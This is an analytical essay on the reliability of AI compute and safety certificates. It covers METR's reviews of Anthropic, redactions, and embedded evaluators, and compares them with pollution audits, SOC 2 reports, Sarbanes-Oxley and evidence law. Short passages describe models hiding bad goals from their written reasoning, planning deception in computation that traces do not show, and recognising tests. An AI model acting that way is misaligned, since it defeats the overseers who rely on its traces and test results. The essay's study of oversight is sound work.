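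Whoever gave the first answer probably believed it, as did the hypothetical engineer who left the reinforcement learning run out of a compute total. The correction also affected METR's judgement. In one of its three remaining significant disagreements with Anthropic, METR held that a model could pursue bad goals without writing about them, especially if training had discouraged it from mentioning them. METR still agreed that the overall risk was low, partly because the models were not very capable.

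METR had asked for more detail in five areas, and the answer changed in one of them. METR picked areas that looked important or unclear, so this result doesn't imply that a fifth of all representations are false. It does show that a follow-up question can be more useful than a longer checklist, since someone at the company has to go back to the records to answer a request for details.

METR also tried to check the answers with Anthropic's staff. It asked the company to let employees see the completed checklist, and it got permission to privately interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies.

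One interview is a weak check, but a few more would make it strong. If half of the relevant employees knew an answer was false and would say so, and METR chose whom to interview at random, one interview would miss the problem half the time and five would miss it about 3% of the time. Volunteers may differ from their colleagues, but Anthropic allowed METR to approach other employees itself, which could reduce this bias.

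METR had to take more on trust about compute. Anthropic shared an estimate of how much more "effective compute" it had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model. Effective compute is the amount of computation that would have given the same performance with older algorithms, so it reflects improvements in method as well as raw computation. Anthropic later explained some of its calculations, but METR could not directly verify the result. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

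### A true conclusion with poor support

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it.

Anthropic had surveyed its own staff about what the model could do. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer choices and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people judge such things. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. A single response can matter in a small survey, and a reader who saw only the summary would have been unlikely to notice the error. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automated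 all of it.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of what it had learned since the model's release, including the results of its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. A one-line certificate reading "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would have been accurate, but it would also have led readers to think that the survey was sound, and perhaps to trust the next similar survey, for a stronger model that nobody had yet used in public.

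Anthropic planned to revise its report in response to METR's review, so METR wrote an updated review to cover the expected changes. METR published both versions and recommended that readers use the original. If it had published only the update, readers would have seen the corrected argument and had less reason to ask why the company's own checks didn't catch the faults.

### Eleven weeks of internal data

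METR got a much closer look later in 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, it examined how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces METR's list of what it saw: test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, records of how much code staff produced and how much AI they used, and internal documents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

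METR got far more than a checklist, but somewhat less than direct access to records of its own choosing. The interviews covered an agreed scope that left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting and analyzing data for the project. They were probably the best people to explain the figures, but they also had some influence over which figures METR saw and in what form.

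METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, compared with the 1.7 that the company had published earlier. Infobae reports METR's explanation that its figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. An outsider who did the same calculation on public models, even without error, would have missed part of the speedup.

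The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

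One of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy is also a factor of 2. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, explains the rule in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. A reader who knew this would probably have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" as reassurance that the company was below the threshold. Yet if an estimate of 1.97 has a symmetrical error with a standard deviation of 0.2, there is a 44% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was more likely too high than too low would lower that chance, but not enough to justify the unqualified wording.

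METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a securities filing the same week, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

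A second METR review of the same August report shows how much the access mattered. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. They could question the reasoning and compare it with what they already knew, but they could easily have repeated a wrong figure from the internal report. Anthropic removed nothing from this review and a great deal from the one with deep access, so a reader who took redactions as a sign of a poor review would have ranked the two wrongly.

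### What redaction does to the reader

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on the acceleration of AI R&D at the company. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, and notes that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

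Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work, and called this a trade-off the company was still weighing.

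The safety argument is serious. If the evidence shows which techniques speed up AI research most, publishing it could help every competitor adopt them. But the commercial argument supports exactly the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which one was the reason for a particular redaction.

According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that its report does not make the evidence transparent and that the public must trust its judgement more than would be ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's reading of difficult data as well as its honesty, and other experts cannot offer a better reading while the evidence is hidden.

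Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator with full access would approve 15% of false claims because it misread the evidence, and that outside experts would catch two-thirds of those mistakes if they could see the evidence too. If the evidence were published, only 5% of false claims would be approved and go uncaught, so a favourable finding could multiply a reader's odds that the claim is true by up to 20. If it were redacted, the finding could multiply those odds by at most about 6.7.

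Readers have some grounds for trusting this finding. METR reported faster progress than Anthropic had told the public, two weeks before the company sold shares for the first time and while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. If Anthropic had used its redactions to protect its reputation, this would have been an obvious conclusion to remove. METR also writes that it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely. A favourable finding with the same redactions would deserve less confidence, because the redacted material might contain reasons for doubt.

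Anthropic had the right to stop publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, and did not use it. Such a veto can deprive readers of the warning an unfavourable review would have given. It does not by itself make a favourable review less reliable, since the evaluator would have been just as likely to approve a false claim without it. But it may lead an evaluator to soften its criticism in the hope of getting something published.

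Redactions do less harm when the evaluator states what they affect. For the 2025 sabotage report, Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred and asked METR to comment on them publicly. METR judged that the redactions were small, had reasonable justifications, and mattered to its assessment in only a few places. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. Readers still have to trust METR, but on a much narrower point.

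A government body could also read the full version. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should want to see the unredacted report on Anthropic and could subpoena the company for it. A regulator with suitable experts could check METR's interpretation without revealing the details to competitors.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both began to place evaluators inside their companies, or closer to them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it will let outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. Anthropic wants these evaluators to be expert and independent, and by independent it means that they hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

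Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute the redactions without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators start with less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators study a narrow question and need approval to publish.

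OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | Who decides on publication | What the company can remove |
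|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, its reasoning traces, written answers | OpenAI must approve | Conclusions about risk that depend on non-public information |
| Anthropic, lowest tier | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | Anything, by refusing approval |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information | The evaluator | Redactions that the evaluator may dispute publicly |
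| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | Roughly what internal risk assessors see, with some exclusions | The evaluator | Redactions in narrow categories, which METR may dispute publicly |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Material within an agreed scope | The assessor, though OpenAI may request a delay | Confidential information |

Anthropic's top tier gives readers more protection than OpenAI's published terms, mainly because METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far. The term "confidential information" could also cover almost anything in an AI company's files. A delay may matter as much as a redaction if the company releases the model in the meantime, because readers would then start using the model before they learned of a problem.

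CNA reports that, in negotiating the terms, both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as talks went on. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access and redactions.

The companies still choose their evaluators. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but KSL notes that AI companies give it the access and tokens (free use of their models) that it needs for its research. An evaluator in this position could hesitate to publish something that might lose it future access. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large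 banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank can't dismiss its examiner because it dislikes a report. METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which suggests that fear of losing access has not silenced it so far.

McCandlish says the acceleration study began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so the narrower redaction rules did not apply. Those rules may not help much with compute, because Anthropic names compute and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive. An evaluator who checked a compute threshold from the inside might still be unable to publish the figures.

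An embedded evaluator should be able to look up some of what METR previously had to ask Anthropic. With access to training records, METR's staff could check whether Anthropic had put pressure on a model's reasoning traces. But Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models from this access. Clubic reports that the company fears architectural leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, and that it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when an issue really warrants it.

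That exclusion affects one item on METR's 2025 checklist. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm that its model did not do an unusually large amount of computation between one visible token and the next. If it did, the model might be able to plan deception without writing any of it down, and reading its traces would reveal little. The answer depends on the model's architecture, and unless Anthropic agrees to share that, even an evaluator working in its office may still have to take the answer on trust.

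## How often do certificates prove wrong, and what makes them more accurate?

Independent teams have re-checked too few AI compute or safety certificates to calculate how often the certificates are wrong. Better figures exist for pollution, because a second team can repeat an auditor's measurement. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists sent engineers back to factories that private auditors had just inspected, and compared the two sets of readings. They also ran a randomised trial to test whether auditors would report more accurately if the factories no longer chose and paid them.

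### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high potential to pollute have had to submit an annual environmental audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual arrangement, in which the factory picks and pays the auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, samples the wastewater and chimney gas, and reports the readings to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

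On paper the system had sensible safeguards. Each audit team needed four people with relevant degrees and could take on at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm couldn't keep the same client for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports.

The prices suggested that some auditors were not taking all the samples. Plants that reported a payment had spent an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), and people in the business said an audit report could cost as little as 10,000. Properly auditing a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000.

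Near the end of the trial's second year, staff from independent engineering colleges visited plants unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, soon after the auditors' visits. The legal limit for soot and dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the usual arrangement reported 93% of plants as within the limit, and 73% as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range, and 59% over the limit.

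A cluster just under a limit can form without cheating. Plants that want to spend as little as possible on filters will aim for that range, and a lenient regulator may have set the limit where most plants already were. But the colleges didn't find the same cluster, as they would have in either case.

Plants also knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have cleaned up for the day, and the auditor may have truthfully recorded a good reading. This innocent explanation is harder to dismiss completely, but it wouldn't explain why an audit cost less than the sampling or why so many readings fell just below the limit.

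### Changing who hires the auditor

The trial covered all 473 plants subject to the audit rule in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

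The table compares the two systems across all the pollutants.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Auditors' passes that were wrong | At least 34% | At least 8% |
| Readings over the limit that auditors passed | At least 65% | At least 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | At most 1.5 | At most 7 |

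The last three rows are calculations from the trial's figures, and they assume that the auditors passed every reading that really was within the limit. This assumption favors the auditors, because if they failed some of those readings, they must have passed more readings over the limit to reach the same number of passes.

Under the usual system, at least a third of the passes were wrong, and a pass gave the regulator very little information. These auditors did worse than the hypothetical spot-checker who signs 40% of false claims. The reform cut the gap between the auditors' pass rate and the true one by 81%, from 28.8 percentage points to 5.4. Given sampling error, the gap after the reform could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points, and at 12 a pass would have a likelihood ratio of only about 3.

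In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to pass at a plant in the reformed system. The same firms reported differently depending on who had hired them and whether anyone might check, so the reform didn't work by finding more honest auditors.

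Because the researchers introduced the reform as a package, we can't tell from the trial how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts need each other. A plant could still bribe an assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the readings, and an auditor who had to win clients would profit from a reputation for leniency even with some re-checks. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the reformed system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the trend. The researchers didn't randomise the timing of the bonus, so something else that changed at the start of that year could have caused the jump.

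About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, which falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which risked the most from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

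### Motorists who want to pass

Most American states leave vehicle emissions tests to private firms, and a motorist who fails at one firm can go to another next time. Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied how competition affects these inspectors, using 28 million tests from more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed vehicles at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

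The study is much larger than the Gujarat trial but gives weaker evidence about accuracy. It did not randomly assign facilities to competitive areas, and it measured pass rates rather than false passes, so some areas may have passed more cars because their cars were cleaner. But facilities did lose customers whose cars they failed, which supports *Customer-Driven Misconduct*'s explanation that inspectors are lenient with people who can take their business elsewhere.

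Lizzeri showed that competition can make certifiers more open, but in a model where certifiers are always truthful. Emissions inspectors can lie, and the motorists who hire them want them to. A developer that can choose among several AI evaluators is in a similar position, so having more evaluators would not by itself make certificates more accurate.

### The Delve affair

Companies that handle other firms' data often need a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant gives an opinion on their security controls. Delve, a start-up that investors valued at $300 million, sold software to help companies get these reports quickly.

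In March 2026 an anonymous group of former customers accused Delve of faking certificates. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the company produced false evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then signed without real testing. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group worked from a leaked spreadsheet and found that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by Captain Compliance, a vendor in the same industry, reports that the spreadsheet linked to draft reports whose test results and conclusions were complete before clients had sent in any evidence.

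Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve says that it doesn't issue the reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what the critics call pre-filled evidence was a set of standard templates.

According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a secondary account openly hostile to the company, Y Combinator, which had backed the start-up, later cut ties with it, and a class action followed. Neither event is a finding by a court or a professional body that the auditors skipped their tests.

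The near-identical wording is weak evidence of fraud, because honest auditors use templates too. It was already a known problem about a month before the accusations, when the Journal of Accountancy quoted Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, complaining about SOC 2 reports that were identical except for the client's logo. Finished test results with nothing to support them would be much stronger evidence. But the leaked documents were drafts, and somebody may have filled in the expected results intending to correct them later. The auditors' working papers could settle the matter, since they should show what each auditor tested and when.

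Even if every accusation is true, 493 out of 494 is not an error rate, because many of Delve's customers may have had good security. If the auditors signed everything, their reports had a likelihood ratio of 1 and were worthless as evidence, but only the reports on customers with poor security were false. We can't tell from the drafts how many of those there were. The leak also came from one company that its critics already suspected. To estimate an error rate for SOC 2 reports, somebody would have to pick reports at random and repeat the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

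### Officers who sign in person

The United States tried a different remedy for false accounts after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its financial reports personally. They must state that, to their knowledge, each report contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and they must take responsibility for the controls meant to bring important information to them. Under another section, an officer who wilfully certifies a false report faces a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison.

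Much of the research on whether such signatures are informative uses an order the SEC issued shortly before the Act. On 27 June 2002 it told the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large companies to certify their earnings figures by 14 August. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no market reaction, either for companies that certified or for those that missed the deadline. Haslem's explanation was that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad" (Florida State University, 2007).

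*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) examined the same order and found the opposite, that the shares of certifying companies rose on average by more than market movements would predict. The two results are hard to reconcile, but neither measures how accurate the certificates were. Share prices react to surprises, so if investors were already 98% sure that a company would certify, its signature could hardly move the price, even if its officers had checked their figures much more carefully because they would have to sign.

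*Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) finds that companies whose officers certified voluntarily were less likely to use accounting choices to inflate their income. It suggests that compulsory certification may therefore make other companies more credible too.

That step is doubtful because companies with clean accounts may be the most willing to sign voluntarily. If so, signatures show which companies are careful without making any of them more careful. Once the law requires every company to sign, a signature no longer distinguishes careful companies from careless ones, and it can help only if the threat of punishment changes what officers do.

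### What a false signature has to cost

For someone who cares only about money, signing a false certificate pays when

gain > chance of punishment × penalty

Suppose an officer would earn a $500,000 bonus by certifying a false compute figure and the penalty is $5 million. The penalty deters the officer only if the chance of punishment is above 10%. At 2%, the expected penalty is $100,000, which is less than the bonus. For a company that would lose $20 million by delaying a release, the million-dollar penalty for a first violation under the American state laws would be too small even if punishment were certain.

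Poor access to records lowers the chance of punishment in two ways. It makes a false figure harder to discover, and it makes it harder to prove that the signer knew the figure was false, as most such rules require. Suppose an officer gains $500,000 by signing a false certificate. If an auditor with the job logs would discover 40% of false certificates, and a prosecutor could prove knowledge in half of those cases because the officer had seen the same logs, the chance of punishment is 20% and a penalty of $2.5 million cancels the gain. If no outsider has the logs and the officer has read only a summary, discovery might fall to 5% and proof to one case in ten. The chance of punishment would then be 0.5%, and the penalty would have to be $100 million.

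The phrase "to the best of my knowledge" contributes to this problem, because an officer who has checked nothing can sign it truthfully. If officers can be punished only for what they knew, they also have a reason not to check. The phrase is still fair to include, since no officer can personally vouch for every job on 50,000 chips.

A certificate would be harder to sign carelessly if it described the officer's own inquiries. The officer might write, "I obtained the job list from the scheduling system, compared it with the chip invoices, and asked the head of training which stages it covered." The officer would know whether that was true, and an investigator could later check it against emails and access records.

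The Gujarat trial suggests that raising the chance of detection can work where heavy penalties on paper have failed. The regulator could already strike off auditors for false reports, but it thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. Auditors in the reformed system reported more pollution from the start, even though the re-checks carried no stated penalty in the first year. The better pay and the fear of losing future assignments probably also helped.

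Whistleblowers can raise the chance of detection even when no auditor has access. If ten engineers know that a compute figure is false, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Their decisions aren't actually independent, because they share an employer and a fear of dismissal. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report fraud, which makes each of them somewhat more likely to speak. According to WeMoral, no Delve insider came forward by name. Whistleblowers also can't expose an honest mistake like the engineer's summary, because nobody involved knows about it.

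### An admission in a prospectus

In the worked example, the developer's admission was much stronger evidence than its denial, with a likelihood ratio of 50 compared with about 2 for the denial. An admission is such strong evidence only if it harms the developer that makes it, so that developers under the limit have no reason to make one.

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic admitted that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, a doubling of the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as making this determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The company added that it had not based the determination on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that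 it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

The admission had drawbacks for Anthropic, because under its policy the company plans to take extra measures at the threshold, including recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. An admission also gives regulators a reason to ask why the company is continuing.

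But Anthropic had reasons to make the statement even if the evidence was thin. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78, and some buyers would have been pleased to hear that the company's research was speeding up. Companies also tend to over-warn in a prospectus, because investors can sue over omitted risks. The SEC doesn't check such statements for investors, and the cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy.

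Five days earlier, METR's review of the August risk report had left open whether Anthropic was already over the threshold, which also made denial more awkward. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company seemed to have crossed it, according to a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces.

These mixed motives make the admission weaker evidence than the one in the worked example. If Anthropic had a 60% chance of making such a statement when it expected the doubling, and a 10% chance when it didn't, the likelihood ratio would be 6 rather than 50. Those percentages are invented, but the ratio must be well below that of an admission that only hurts the speaker.

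An admission about expectations is also hard to check. As Zinner points out, the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not describe them in its assessment because Anthropic had redacted them.

Another admission in the same prospectus deserves more weight, because it would not attract investors and the company's own records can confirm it. In the first version, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before. The admission also weakens Anthropic's denials, because a company that notices acceleration late will sometimes sincerely report that it is below the threshold when it has already crossed it. A reader should therefore give less weight to "not yet", even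 from a company they believe to be honest.

### Applying this to AI

AI developers today choose their outside evaluators, much as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors. Even the Illinois law lets developers choose their auditors, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead assign auditors from a register and pay them from a levy on developers. An evaluator such as METR, which depends on developers for access rather than fees, would also need a right of access that the developer couldn't withdraw.

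Random assignment works best when there are many auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Far fewer organisations can evaluate a frontier model. If a regulator picks at random from a list of three, a developer has a one-in-three chance of getting its favourite.

A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a training run. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and take another sample, but nobody will spend months and many millions of dollars training a model again to count the operations. A second auditor can extract the logs again and recalculate the total, which would catch arithmetic mistakes and careless work by the first auditor. But both auditors will miss a run that somebody deleted from the logs before they arrived.

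Safety tests are easier to re-check, because the model still exists after the first test. A regulator could require the developer to keep the exact version tested, and send a second team to repeat a random fifth of the tests without telling the first team which ones. The second team would have to run each test several times. An unannounced visit can catch a factory that cleans up only on audit day, but a model may recognise a test even without notice, so evaluation awareness would remain a problem.

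Incentives were the main problem in Gujarat, where the same firms produced much better reports once the terms they worked under changed. Some failures in AI evaluation have other causes. METR had no evident reason to favor GPT-5.6 Sol and still couldn't produce a time horizon it trusted. A bonus for accuracy would not have helped, and no one could have calculated it, because no second measurement was reliable enough to compare with the first.

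Measuring the error rate of AI certificates by re-checking them would take a long time. If independent teams re-checked ten randomly chosen certificates and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To bring that upper limit below 5%, they would need to re-check 59 certificates without finding an error.

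## What would a court do with such a certificate?

A court can require the signer of a certificate to explain under oath how they knew what it states, an explanation most readers never get. It can also refuse to consider the certificate at all. Lawyers distinguish admissibility, which is whether the court may consider a piece of evidence, from weight, which is how much the evidence counts once admitted. A judge may therefore admit a certificate and then find that it proves almost nothing.

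Judges would have to assess compute and safety certificates under rules developed in cases about railway accidents, drug tests and mortgages. American federal courts apply the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states have largely copied.

### What the signer knows

Rule 602 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Need for Personal Knowledge*, requires enough evidence to support a finding that a witness has personal knowledge of a matter before the witness may testify to it. The official note explains that the witness must have had a chance to observe the fact and must actually have observed it. A witness who only heard about the fact secondhand may sometimes repeat what they heard but, according to the note, may not testify to the fact itself.

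The officer in the invented example signed a certificate for a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP after reading an engineer's summary. The officer could tell a court what was in the summary, but not how much computation the run used. Judges often infer that senior managers know about matters within their own department, so a court might be more willing to accept testimony about the run from a head of training than from a finance chief.

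The signed certificate may also be hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. *Rule 802. The Rule Against Hearsay* (2011) excludes hearsay unless an exception applies. The official introduction to *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) lists perception, memory and narration among the things a court weighs in a witness. A lawyer can test all three by questioning the person who signed the certificate, but can't do this if that person doesn't testify.

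A certificate is also much easier to use against the company that signed it than in the company's favour. If a developer offers its own certificate to prove that it stayed under a limit, the certificate is hearsay. The hearsay rule doesn't exclude the same certificate when a regulator offers it against the developer, because a party's own statements are admissible against that party. The comment to the Tennessee Rules of Evidence's *Rule 602* adds that such admissions need not rest on first-hand knowledge. If the regulator is suing over a false certificate, the certificate isn't hearsay, because the regulator is using it only to prove that the company made the statement.

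English civil courts, by contrast, have admitted hearsay since the Civil Evidence Act 1995 and consider its faults when deciding how much weight to give it. Under the Act, judges consider, among other things, whether the party relying on the statement could reasonably have called the person who made it as a witness, whether that person had a motive to misrepresent the facts, and whether the statement passed through several people. The EU's courts evaluate evidence freely, and look at where a document came from, whom it was addressed to and whether the account seems sound.

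American agencies are also less strict about evidence than American courts. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the Supreme Court let an agency refuse disability benefits based on written reports by doctors who never testified. But most of those doctors had examined the claimant, and he had not used his right to summon them. An officer who has read only a summary is less able to vouch for the facts than a doctor who has examined the patient.

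### Records and the people who keep them

Job logs are much easier to get into court than a certificate about them. *Rule 803. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* (2018) admits a business record if someone with knowledge made it, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The business must also have kept the record in the course of regular activity and routinely made such records. The other side can keep the record out by showing that its source or how it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

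A custodian, the person in charge of the records, can confirm these conditions by testifying in court. Since 2000, the custodian has also been able to confirm them in a written certification under Rule 902(11), which takes the place of a live witness, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas explained in a 2021 criminal case. The committee that drafted the change wanted to spare parties the expense of witnesses who appear only to explain how a company keeps its files. A party that relies on a certification must give reasonable written notice and make both the certification and the record available for inspection.

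In a civil case, anyone who certifies foreign records, such as those of an overseas data centre, must be subject to a criminal penalty in the country where they sign if the certification is false.

The custodian need not have made the records or witnessed the events they describe. A custodian of job logs would have to know how the scheduling software creates entries and how the company stores them, but not what any particular job was for.

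Courts can require very little proof that the person who signed a certificate was responsible for the records. In its *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2011), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho inferred this from the title "Custodian of Records" printed under the signature line. Even if the records are admitted, the other side can still argue that they are incomplete or wrong.

Logs that software produces without human input may not be hearsay, since many courts hold that a machine does not make a "statement". The party offering the logs must still show that the system works. Rule 902(13), added in 2017, lets a qualified person do this by certifying that an electronic process produces an accurate result. The trial lawyer Gregory Joseph gives the example of a security system's entry and exit records, and a scheduler's job log seems similar.

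None of these certifications covers conclusions drawn from the records. A custodian who writes "these are true copies of the scheduler's records" has not certified whether the model used more than 10^26 FLOP, because someone still has to decide which jobs count and add up their compute. Rule 1006 lets a court admit a summary or calculation in place of records too bulky to examine at trial, but the other side must have the chance to inspect the originals. A developer could therefore use a spreadsheet to prove the total, provided it made the underlying logs available.

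Rule 803(7) provides a way to prove completeness. The absence of an entry can be evidence that an event didn't happen, if the business regularly recorded such events and nothing suggests that the records are untrustworthy. If the scheduler logs every job on a cluster, a gap in the log is some evidence that no job ran there during that time, but it isn't evidence about clusters that the scheduler doesn't control.

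### Records made for a dispute

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) arose from a collision between a train and a car at a level crossing in Massachusetts on 25 December 1940. Two days later, the engineer who drove the train gave a statement at a railway freight office to an assistant superintendent of the railway and a representative of the state's utilities commission. The engineer died before the trial, and the railway offered his statement as a record made in the regular course of business.

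In *Hoffman v. Palmer* (1942), the trial court had refused to admit a train engineer's statement about an accident. The Second Circuit compared the statement with a conductor's report that a company had wanted for use in possible litigation. It also quoted an old judicial complaint about ship captains' formal accounts of damage at sea, in which "the waves are almost always mountain high, the winds never less than a hurricane".

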